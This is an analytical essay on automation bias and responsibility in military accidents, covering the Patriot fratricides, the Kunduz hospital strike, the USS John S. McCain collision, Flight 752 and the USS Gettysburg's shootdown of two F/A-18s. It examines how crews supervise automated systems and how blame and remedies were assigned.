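Hawley thought it unrealistic to assume, as Vane's question did, that a well-motivated crew could stay alert. Sustained attention is hard mental work, especially when nothing unusual happens for hours. A Patriot operator might check classification after classification and find each one correct. The checks then seem pointless, and the operator has little experience of what an error looks like.

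Hawley and Mares described a further problem as a catch-22. Engineers automate a task because a computer can do it better than a person, and then leave the person to judge when the computer is wrong. To do that, the operator needs knowledge that the computer lacks, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little. The symbol, the missing IFF reply and the approaching track all came through the same system, and the crew had no data link to show that a pair of Tornados was returning to base. They had no other evidence and a missile seemed to be heading for them, so it was not foolish to trust a computer that was nearly always right. The Defense Science Board complained that a battery could be "very much alone", and this isolation also explains why the crew could not supervise the computer.

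People also respond more slowly when they are not in active control. When something odd appears, an operator who has only been monitoring has the same short time to respond, but must first work out roughly where every aircraft is, which an operator tracking by hand would already know. Hands-on skills also fade. Simulators help, but trainers find it hard to recreate the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene. Experiments on people who receive automated advice test parts of this explanation more directly than accident reports can.

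Hawley wrote that with an inadequately trained crew, an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system". In semi-automatic mode, a crew that approves every recommendation adds a delay but no judgement. In Hawley's words, "a warm body at the system's control station" could then satisfy the requirement for human control. An organisation can also hold the operator responsible for a decision that the operator was in no position to make.

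Training can only partly prepare Patriot crews to supervise automated fire. Hawley and Mares cited an estimate that a novice needs 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. Commanders therefore also need to limit when they use automatic mode. Hawley did not want to abolish it, because a heavy missile attack could overwhelm crews approving each shot. The Defense Science Board also thought such an attack would require the largely automatic design, but that the design was a poor match for a war with nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties.

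### Which lessons lasted

The Army replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This would have prevented the launch that destroyed the F/A-18, because returning a launcher to ready would no longer be enough to fire a missile. It would have been less help to the Tornado if the crew had consented to the engagement, as their training encouraged.

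A new software version, tested in 2006, was meant to correct many of the faults exposed in the war. The Army also tried a larger battalion control centre, modelled on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should conduct engagements alone. Hawley's team observed that crews completed the scheduled training events for the test but did not reach the required performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

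This result is useful for the substitution test because different crews, with newer software and several years' warning, made errors like those of 2003. It supports Hawley's view that the problem went beyond the individuals involved, but it doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of poor training. Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units still mostly ignored the human performance problems.

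Hawley's team then worked with the Army's air defence school to demonstrate better training, using expert instructors and repeated practice with feedback. The demonstration was well received, and units could later acquire the extra training equipment. But the Army did not restructure its courses around the method, the step he considered most important. It also kept moving people between jobs before they became experts.

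In 2017 Hawley thought the most important lasting change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. Trainees learned to question its classifications and practised handling incidents like those of 2003. The Army had increased oversight of firing decisions, and the Air Force still controlled permission to fire. But courses were not substantially longer, much of the new material was added to old curricula, and crews still did not stay in their jobs long enough to become proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred during software tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

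Hawley was describing the fate of his own recommendations, so outside evidence matters. By early 2011 Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, had written about the latest Patriot test that the system required a level of expertise "that exceeds the current Army training standard". The Army tested another software version, Build 7, between May 2012 and January 2013, according to Gilmore's office, DOT&E. Hawley did not say in 2017 which tests he meant, so Gilmore's remark from six years earlier is the firmest independent support for his view.

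## Three accidents and their remedies, 2015 to 2020

Three accidents between 2015 and 2020 led to different mixtures of punishment and redesign. An American gunship destroyed a hospital in Afghanistan, an American destroyer turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and an Iranian missile unit shot down an airliner outside Tehran. The destroyer accident did not involve a decision to fire, and the screens that misled the crew controlled the ship's steering and engines. It is a useful comparison because the Navy decided to replace the interface.

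### The hospital in Kunduz, October 2015

On 28 September 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people in northern Afghanistan. Two days later American and Afghan special forces fought their way back in and occupied the provincial police chief's compound. They expected to stay for 24 hours, but on the night of 2 October they were still there, after almost four days of fighting with little rest.

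That night the Afghans planned to clear the Taliban from an Afghan intelligence service building about 500 metres away. The American ground commander agreed to support them with an AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that circles a target while firing at it. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital about 400 metres beyond the building. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to several American headquarters that week. Since October 2014, the hospital had also been on US Central Command's no-strike list, a database of places that its forces must not attack.

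U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) contains the account of Major General William Hickman, who investigated the strike. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so its crew missed their usual briefing. On the way, a data link failed, though the crew still had voice radio. The link was headquarters' main means of following the aircraft in real time and the only system that could have sent the crew no-strike data in flight. Hickman called this a "data sharing choke point".

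The gunship's crew over Kunduz moved to a wider orbit to avoid a threat from the ground. At that distance their instruments located points in the city less accurately. A controller, the soldier who directed air strikes for the ground commander, then radioed the coordinates of the intelligence building. The operator of the gunship's television camera pointed it at the coordinates and saw an open field. He searched nearby for something that could be the target and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital.

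The navigator asked whether the large compound was the right one. Fifteen seconds later the controller replied that it was, after the ground commander had checked with the Afghans. The navigator had not read out the compound's coordinates, and neither the controller nor the commander could see it or the intended building, so they were confirming only a vague description. Meanwhile another crew member changed the target stored in the fire-control system to the hospital's position. The crew's equipment now displayed a guess as if it were data, as the large screen on the Vincennes had done with its "F-14" tag.

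The crew reported nine men walking around the compound. The controller answered that the men were hostile because the Taliban held the compound. Hickman found that this violated the commander's tactical guidance.

When the aircraft returned overhead, the camera operator re-entered the original coordinates, and this time the camera settled on the intelligence building. He told the crew that the building looked like a county prison and asked them to be certain of the target before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy" and the pilot did not respond. The navigator then told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field and asked for a description of the target. The open field was the earlier, less accurate result.

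Through an interpreter, the Afghans described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which the controller said was on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, but the intelligence building's only vehicle gate was on the south. The crew decided that the description fitted the hospital, and one of them later wrote that they had known this "with 100% certainty". Officers in the Navy's simulators had also kept their first judgement of a contact when later evidence contradicted it.

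The ground commander heard automatic gunfire and believed, from a tracking display, that the Afghan convoy had reached the target and was pinned down. The convoy was about nine kilometres away. He authorised the strike as self-defence, although the crew had seen no hostile act. The crew had also seen nobody carrying weapons, but they did not tell him.

The gunship's crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes. About a minute before firing they radioed its coordinates to headquarters, but the officer there did not acknowledge the message. The crew began firing at 02:08 and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. Doctors Without Borders staff started contacting American officials at 02:19. A controller at headquarters asked the crew whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre to the south, and they answered that all of it was landing around the T-shaped building. At 02:33 an officer matched the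 coordinates to the hospital on the headquarters' map, and the strike ended about five minutes later. Hickman counted at least 30 dead, but Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

The failed data link only partly explains the strike. Headquarters had the hospital on its map, so if the crew had read out the compound's coordinates an hour earlier, an officer could have told them by radio that it was the hospital. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* added that the hospital had no recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night. MSF staff had put two of the organisation's flags on the roof the afternoon before the strike.

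### The controls of the USS John S. McCain, August 2017

At 05:24 on 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer had been overtaking the tanker in a marked shipping lane when the sailor at the helm seemed to lose control of the steering.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian American agency that investigates transport accidents, described the accident in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The ship's steering worked throughout. The bridge crew controlled steering and engine thrust on touch screens. They could transfer control of either from one station to another, and Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* pointed out that they could also do this by accident.

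The crew accidentally transferred steering control while moving thrust control to the lee helm, a second station where another sailor handles the engines. The helm station could no longer turn the rudder, and the crew took this for a steering failure. They were running the system in backup manual mode, which removed the safeguard against accidental transfers, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*.

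The port and starboard throttles no longer matched, so the engines drove the ship unevenly. Sailors in after steering, a compartment from which a crew can control the rudder directly, then briefly put the rudder to port. Both problems helped to swing the destroyer left across the tanker's bow. Nobody on the destroyer's bridge warned nearby ships by radio, although the captain's standing orders required this, and the tanker's master could not have recognised the danger in time.

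When the ship did not respond to the helm, the crew had good reason to suspect the steering gear. To find the real problem, they had to think to ask which station was in control while the ship was in a crowded strait with a tanker close by. The maritime news site gCaptain described the bridge system as a poorly understood mass of buttons, gauges and software that sailors had operated for years without a major accident because they found ways to make do. That record may have made the system look safer than it was, much as years of uneventful flights did in northern Iraq before 1994.

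### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, January 2020

At about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January 2020, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran's commanders expected a counterattack, so they put air defences on the highest alert and moved mobile missile units to positions around Tehran, but left the airspace over the city open. Flight 752 took off from Imam Khomeini airport at 06:12, and within three minutes a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had fired at it. All 176 people aboard died.

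The unit was an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and has a crew of three or four. The crew must align the vehicle's direction indicator so that bearings on the screen match real ones. Iranian investigators put the alignment error at 105 degrees, and a Canadian government team accepted this as likely in Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*. An error of that size would have made an airliner to the southeast, climbing away from the airport, appear to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said the air-defence network had warned units several times that night of incoming cruise missiles.

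According to Iran's account, the operator detected the target at 06:13:56. He reported it to his coordination centre at 06:14:19, but the message never arrived. At 06:14:39 he fired without an answer, and 30 seconds later he fired a second missile. Hajizadeh said the operator had only ten seconds to decide. By the official times, he had 43 seconds between detecting the aircraft and firing, and he spent the last 20 waiting for a reply.

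Hajizadeh suggested that the communications network might have been overloaded or jammed. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more plausible. Either way, Iran's procedure required the centre's approval, so the operator should not have fired if the message was lost. The operator believed a cruise missile was coming and, like the crew that shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988, expected an attack. A misaligned bearing should not have changed the aircraft's displayed height or speed, so he may have had some evidence that it was not a missile, but Iran did not publish what else was on his screen or what he checked.

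### Who was at fault

Hickman concluded that leaders at many levels had failed in Kunduz. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan and had ordered the investigation, accepted some of Hickman's general findings, including those on staffing, confusion about the rules for using force, and the data link. He rejected others as "unrelated to the proximate cause". Censors deleted much of that section from the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how much the rejected findings would have added.

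The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. According to CENTCOM (2016), Campbell acted on 12 of them. He suspended or removed people from command, reprimanded or counselled others, ordered retraining, and sent five out of the country. Five cases went to General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command, including that of an officer whom Campbell had already removed. Four received letters of reprimand or admonishment, and boards reviewed the flight certification of three aircrew. Another commander reprimanded the fifth, who had to recertify in his or her specialty.

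These penalties were administrative, not criminal. The senior commanders said they chose them because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed. Campbell found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but Central Command explained that it typically reserved the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan had written that the strike "may amount to a war crime". Lack of intent counts in the crew's favour, but it doesn't excuse the navigator for failing to pass on the camera operator's second reading. That reading was available in the aircraft at the time, so this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight.

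After the McCain collision, the Navy and the NTSB weighed the crew's conduct and the conditions they worked in differently. The Navy called the accident and the destroyer USS Fitzgerald's collision two months earlier preventable, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report*. The McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, Professional Mariner reported.

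The following year the NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures, as the probable cause. It listed the crew's confusion, their failure to follow emergency procedures, and the backup manual mode as contributing factors. Finding 23, reprinted in PassageMaker, was that the design of the touch-screen controls had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

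The two accounts share many facts but assign responsibility differently. A later lessons sheet, the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, lists "failures" by the ship's leadership and watchstanders. These include the bridge's decision to move thrust control in a congested waterway, but also the Navy's policy on transmitting ships' identification data, which no watchstander wrote. The NTSB's version doesn't clear Sanchez, since he was responsible for the bridge and the crew broke his standing orders on warning other ships. But on that version, his guilty plea could not explain why the Navy had given his crew that equipment with so little training.

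Iran first denied that a missile had hit Flight 752. Within hours of the crash, bulldozers were clearing the site. After three days officials admitted the shootdown and attributed it to "human error", which Hajizadeh described as the hasty decision of one person. Iran's final accident report, in March 2021, gave much the same explanation. World of Aviation quoted its conclusion that the air-defence operator had mistakenly identified the aircraft as hostile. Iran's accident investigators treated the conduct of the military, which had fired the missiles, as outside their scope.

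Canada lost 55 citizens in the crash. Its Transportation Safety Board accepted Iran's invitation to visit the site, according to the board's chair and its director of air investigations (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021, *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*). But the board had only expert status in Iran's investigation and could not share what it learned with the Canadian government's forensic team. The team instead used classified intelligence, public videos and Iran's reports.

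The forensic team agreed with Iran that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat. It found no evidence of premeditation and nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without approval. But it concluded that his error should not have been enough to destroy an airliner. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying flights from the airport as "low" and relied on a single protection, which was to require military clearance for every departure. Flight 752 received this clearance at 05:55. Either the missile unit never learned of it or the operator did not use it, and Iran did not explain which. Iran also issued no warning to airlines before the flight left.

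The Canadian team's criticism of the operator's immediate commanders depends on whether the unit was tracking the nine flights that left the airport that night before Flight 752. If it was, each would have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and commanders had many chances to notice. Iran claimed that the unit moved at 04:54 and stayed on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. The previous departure was at 05:39, so on Iran's account Flight 752 would have been the first departing airliner the operator saw after the move. The team thought it unlikely that a unit would stay on standby during such an alert. Even if Iran was right, someone put a missile unit into service beside an international airport without checking which way its radar pointed.

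Canada was seeking compensation from Iran, so it was not a neutral party. Its team had no access to the witnesses or the operator, and outsiders cannot check its classified evidence. Its argument about the open airspace is the best-supported part of its case, because it rests on published flight times and statements by Iranian officials.

Iran initially charged six people, and military prosecutor Gholam Abbas Torki later announced indictments against ten. When the Canadian team reported, Iran had not published the defendants' names, their ranks, the charges or the evidence, so outsiders could not tell how far up the chain of command the prosecution had gone. Indicting ten people is hard to reconcile with the claim that one person's hasty decision caused the disaster.

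### What each remedy changed

Each accident exposed a condition that could mislead another crew. The table compares these conditions with the remedies that officials announced.

| Accident | Condition that misled the crew | Remedy aimed at it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz | No-strike data depended on a link that failed in flight | Load the database on aircraft before take-off | A crew may not check it, or the list may be wrong |
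| John S. McCain | Touch screens allowed an accidental transfer of control | Mechanical controls from summer 2020 | Poor training and oversight |
| Flight 752 | A misaligned radar and a lost message | None that Iran had described by 2021 | The same sequence of errors |

Besides disciplining people, commanders in Afghanistan verified the coordinates of MSF's sites and similar facilities, gave MSF direct contact details for the American command centre, and retrained over 9,000 personnel on the rules for using force. The training was a reasonable response, because Hickman found that many commanders could not explain those rules. Loading the no-strike list before take-off was the most specific remedy, because aircraft no longer depended on a link in flight to get it.

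Checking the no-strike list after finding the compound would probably have helped the gunship's crew. But the list could not have corrected the inaccurate first reading or the ground commander's belief about the convoy. Such a list also needs regular updating, and no-strike data became an issue again after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

The Navy went further and changed the equipment. In August 2019 officials announced that mechanical controls would replace the touch screens on destroyers. With a pair of levers, a sailor can see and feel whether the port and starboard throttles match, and nobody can transfer throttle control to another station by touching the wrong part of a screen. But physical throttles alone would not prevent an accidental transfer of steering. That also depended on the backup mode, and the first of the seven recommendations in Maritime Professional's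 *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision* was for permanent guidance to destroyers with this bridge system.

The announcement came about two years after the collision. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shootdown, officers were still working out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing. The response to the collision may have been faster because a civilian agency with no stake in the Navy's reputation had criticised the interface in public, or because throttle levers are a familiar and fairly simple replacement. Three accidents are too few to tell which mattered more. Replacing the controls did not address the weak oversight that the NTSB considered the main cause.

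As far as outsiders could see, Iran's only remedy was prosecutions. Its final report mentioned corrective actions but did not describe them. After the shootdown, Iran's military reassessed the risk, this time including the chain of errors that had led to the shootdown, and again concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly without further protection. On that reasoning, an airliner leaving Tehran during another such alert would depend on the same military clearance as Flight 752, with no published assurance that the missile crews would know about the clearance.

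## USS Gettysburg fires on its own aircraft, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F fighters that were about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one fighter just after its crew of two ejected, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other fighter. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both fighters for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area. The Gettysburg carried a later version of the Aegis combat system used on the Vincennes.

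Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded another carrier's escort group, oversaw the command investigation. The Navy published a redacted version on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the shootdown to too little joint training, and to a lack of cohesion in the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up insistently when a senior officer is about to make a mistake. The announcement did not mention faulty equipment, although the investigators had found a good deal of it.

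### Seven days out of 45

A carrier strike group consists of an aircraft carrier, its aircraft and the warships that protect it. Captain Justin Hodges of the Gettysburg was in charge of the Truman group's defence against missiles and aircraft, while an officer on the carrier controlled the defending fighters. Wing Commander Dhruv Shukla of the Indian Air Force analysed this division of control in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), using the redacted report. Under the group's system of "command by negation", each officer could act without asking first, and the admiral on the carrier could overrule them.

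This arrangement works only if the officers know one another's plans. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It rejoined the Truman in the Red Sea on 18 December. Air Force Times reported that a strike group official told investigators that joint training before deployment had lasted only two days, and that they had rushed through a list of tasks with no chance to correct what went wrong.

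On 21 December the group launched its first strike on Houthi positions. The Gettysburg's officers had not taken part in the planning. They had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but the slides did not include the plan for the defending fighters or the ranges at which fighters would hand targets over to ships.

The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the group expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him, and he raised his concern with his superiors. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, a US official said in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Gettysburg's crew therefore had reason to expect another missile.

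### The data link and the IFF faults

Ships and aircraft exchange their positions over a radio data link called Link 16. Each fighter uses it to transmit its own location and identity, which other units can display as a friendly symbol. The Gettysburg lost the link at about 18:00 that evening and got it back just after 21:00. (Times here are GMT, three hours behind Yemen.) The long outage alone cannot explain the shootdown, which came more than two hours after the link returned. But the link had also dropped repeatedly in the preceding days, and investigators listed a problem with the self-identification messages among the ship's deficiencies.

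The IFF equipment was even less reliable. It used Mode 5, an encrypted signal that only friendly forces can answer. The display sometimes showed old replies or left out new ones, and the system sometimes failed to match replies with tracks from the group's shared radar network. Shukla counted an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the ship's log for the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours before it, Mode 5 failed five times. The crew reset the equipment each time but did not tell the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF. Shukla's counts call for some caution because he wrongly placed the shootdown in a bombing campaign that began three months later, but The War Zone also quoted investigators on the frequent failures.

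A new watch took over in the combat information center while the fighters were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.

The meaning of a missing reply depends on how well the equipment works. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good IFF set displays the replies of 99 friendly aircraft in 100, and that an enemy missile never replies. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a fault hides one friendly reply in four, silence is only four times as likely from a missile, and a crew should want more evidence before firing. How much weight a watch gave a blank display could therefore depend on whether it knew the IFF was failing.

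Investigators found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. This is automation bias, but the watch could hardly have allowed for a fault that nobody had told them about.

### A gap in the radar picture

The cruiser's helicopter was also returning, and the crew had reduced the ship's main radar coverage so the helicopter could land safely. They restored full coverage only shortly before firing. The E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

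Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that he believed an operator on the Gettysburg had received a friendly IFF reply from the fighter before the crew reduced the radar coverage. When the radar found the aircraft again, the watch identified it as an incoming missile. This is an allegation, because Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation ended. If it is right, the watch lost the fighter's identification along with its track, much as the AWACS crew lost the symbol for the Black Hawks in 1994.

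Most of the aircraft had landed by 21:51, but some defensive fighters, the refuelling aircraft and the Hawkeye were still flying. The watch on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier. They labelled the two approaching fighters "unknown" instead of "friendly".

### Two missiles and almost five minutes

In Shukla's timeline, the two tracks were detected at 23:23. Hodges dealt with them together with the tactical action officer and the officer responsible for the ship's air defence. A minute later the ship announced by radio that it was engaging, and fired. It fired at the second track about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times gives the launch times as 23:25 and 23:26, so on either account Hodges decided within about three minutes.

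The first fighter, which had been refuelling other aircraft, was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was about five miles behind, at 5,000 feet. The crews had set up for landing and turned off their electronic warfare equipment.

The first crew saw the launch and thought the missile was chasing a drone, but ejected when it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming. The pilot lit the afterburners and decided to wait one more second before ejecting, and by then the missile's motor had burned out. Nobody had warned the ship's helicopter either, and the flash of the first launch washed out the picture in its crew's night-vision goggles.

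At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the ship had reported as a missile. Someone then said on a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who followed the fighting on the admiral's behalf, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. The War Zone reported that crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so people seem to have objected without anyone in authority giving the order.

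A cease-fire order could have prevented the second shot only if it had reached the Gettysburg in the 40 seconds between the launches. Most of the five-minute delay came after the second shot, but it was still dangerous because the ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing on it.

Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Whether he could have depends on when the friendly markings appeared on his staff's displays. His staff had time to object if the markings appeared before the first launch, but if the lawyer's observation at 23:25 was the first sign of trouble, the admiral had well under a minute to stop the shot.

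### What the force knew and what the captain knew

The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to Hodges. They also wrote that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Both findings can be true only if "available" includes information that Hodges did not have. The table separates what people elsewhere knew from what had reached the Gettysburg's watch.

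| Fact | Who knew it | What the Gettysburg's watch had |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft were still flying | The carrier's approach controllers and the aircrews | A belief that all had landed |
| The tracks were friendly | Strike group staff, at the latest just after the first launch | Two tracks labelled "unknown" |
| IFF was failing | The earlier watch, from repeated resets | A belief that it was working |
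| Strike aircraft had joined the air defence | The carrier and Hodges himself | Hodges's objection to the change, but no full plan |

Task & Purpose quoted the finding that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". That finding covers the group as a whole and does not establish that Hodges had enough information on his own display. The published accounts do not settle what his display showed. Nobody has publicly identified a readout that Hodges ignored, comparable to the airliner's altitude that the Vincennes's air-warfare adviser ignored.

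The ship's last automatic check may have misled him further. According to Eyer, Aegis queries every target by Mode 5 before a launch and will not fire at one that gives a friendly reply. A captain who trusts this check may take the fact that Aegis allows a launch as confirmation that the target is not friendly. But with the IFF failing, Aegis could allow the launch because a friendly aircraft's reply had been lost.

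Hodges can still fairly be criticised because he knew the air plan had changed that night and found the change worrying. Before the tracks appeared, someone on his ship could have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. Asking would have been much harder in the two or three minutes afterwards, since any cruise missile would have been closing on the group while he waited for an answer.

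### The Navy's case against the captain

The investigators called Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They cited the state of the ship's equipment and the poor proficiency of its watch teams, and held that Hodges could have understood and mitigated both. On this view, he was at fault for entering a battle with IFF that his crew kept resetting, without making sure that every watch and the strike group knew about the problem.

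This is the strongest part of the Navy's case because the log entries existed before the shootdown, so it does not depend on hindsight. Business Insider reported that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the systems that linked the Gettysburg with other units early in the deployment. A captain is responsible for watch handovers, and a warning about the IFF at the handover would have taken one sentence. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that officials also said the incident was preventable despite the pressure of combat.

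The same argument applies to Hodges's superiors. If the degradation was known early in the deployment, they had the same months in which to act, and they let the ship take charge of the group's air defence three days after it rejoined. The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond Hodges's control, had constrained him, and wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown.

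Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, applied this to himself when he endorsed the report. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, in both its equipment and its proficiency. He thought a better assessment would have led to more questions and better support for the ships. Senior officers rarely name themselves among the causes of an accident. In the Vincennes case, for example, Admiral Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran. The Navy has not disclosed whether Wikoff's admission had any consequences.

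### Hodges's departure and the undisclosed penalties

Hodges left the Gettysburg on 30 January 2025, ten months before the Navy published the investigation. The Navy's notice, *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), described an ordinary handover in which Captain John Lucas "relieved" him. The Navy uses that word for any change of command and also when it dismisses a captain, so some later press accounts that Hodges "was relieved" read like reports of a dismissal.

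Hodges probably left command because his normal tour had ended. He had taken command in February 2023, and The Washington Times described two years as standard. Eyer wrote that the Navy had not fired Hodges but that his career was over. The timing and the unusual ceremony at sea, which *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) remarked on, leave some doubt. The Navy was much more explicit about the Truman's captain, whom it dismissed for a loss of confidence after the carrier hit a merchant ship in February 2025.

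Officials withheld details of the other penalties. In the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior Navy official said they ranged from taking away a sailor's watch qualification until the sailor requalified, to procedures under military law. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," the official said.

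The Navy may have good reasons to protect junior sailors from publicity, but when it reports only that it took "appropriate" action, aircrew who nearly died have little way to tell whether anyone was held accountable. Members of the fighter squadron circulated the shot-down pilot's account, which then appeared on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing another such incident or being held accountable.

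### Software repairs and new training

A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault "was not just a cruiser issue" and had appeared "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had fought in the region, and their use of Aegis in combat had exposed several software problems. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, almost as much as the roughly $60 million fighter had cost. The officer said the Navy was still working through the backlog.

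The Navy also started 15 training initiatives under the centre that teaches tactics to surface crews. Hakimzadeh recommended sending his report to dozens of commands. Shukla wrote that the group sharply cut back flying after the shootdown and tightened its air-defence procedures. These measures make another mistaken launch less likely, but they also make it harder to fight. The Navy has published no test results showing how well the repairs or the training work.

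Eyer alleged, more seriously, that the Navy's engineers had delivered the Gettysburg's software with faults they had not disclosed to the crew. He wrote that Link 16 identity messages, Mode 5 replies and reports from electronic warfare operators could all get stuck in the system, and that the problem with the operators' reports had been known since 2021. On the night of the shootdown, an operator identified the fighter from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report never got through.

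The Navy has since confirmed faults in the Aegis software, specifically in its handling of IFF. It has not confirmed that anyone knew of the faults and kept them from the crew. If Eyer was right, the investigators should have asked who decided that the software was fit to go to sea, and answering that would require examining how the military buys and tests software.

### What disciplining one crew could have done

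If the Navy had removed Hodges and retrained his watch but done nothing else, other Aegis crews would still have had IFF software that sometimes failed to display friendly replies, and their captains would have learned only that a colleague had made a bad decision.

The IFF fault also cannot fully explain the shootdown. Other American warships fought with the same fault for months without shooting down one of their own aircraft, though theirs may have been less severe or they may have had fewer friendly aircraft flying towards them at night. The Gettysburg differed in having a failing IFF, a watch that did not know it was failing, and a crew that had barely worked with the carrier, all at once. A captain could have at least partly corrected the last two problems.

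Discipline was most likely to help with the unreported failures. When a crew resets its equipment and tells nobody, the next watch gets no warning and engineers lose evidence that the same fault is appearing on many ships. It is reasonable to hold officers to the order to report such failures. But a captain who admits that his IFF fails eleven times a day risks losing his place in the strike group, so the Navy has to make reporting the failures safer for his career than not reporting them.

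Johnston's substitution test gives different results for the decision to fire and the watch handover. Given an "unknown" track, a trusted IFF set that showed no reply and a missile attack earlier that night, many qualified captains would probably have fired. Fewer would have let the watch change without mentioning the IFF. The crew are therefore responsible mostly for their conduct in the hours before the tracks appeared, while people who were not on the ship are mostly responsible for the software and the seven days in 45.

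Friendly fire also brought down American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. That loss would repeat the Gettysburg's errors only if investigators found a similar cause, such as a hidden IFF fault or a crew that did not know the fighters were there. The Navy's Aegis repairs could have made a difference only if an Aegis ship was involved.

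## Experiments on people who receive automated advice

After an accident, investigators can establish that a crew believed a wrong symbol or a blank IFF display, but they can't put other crews in the same situation to see how many would have believed it too. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run a simpler version of that test by giving people a task and a computer that sometimes gives bad advice.

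Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong cue without checking it or despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because no alarm sounded.

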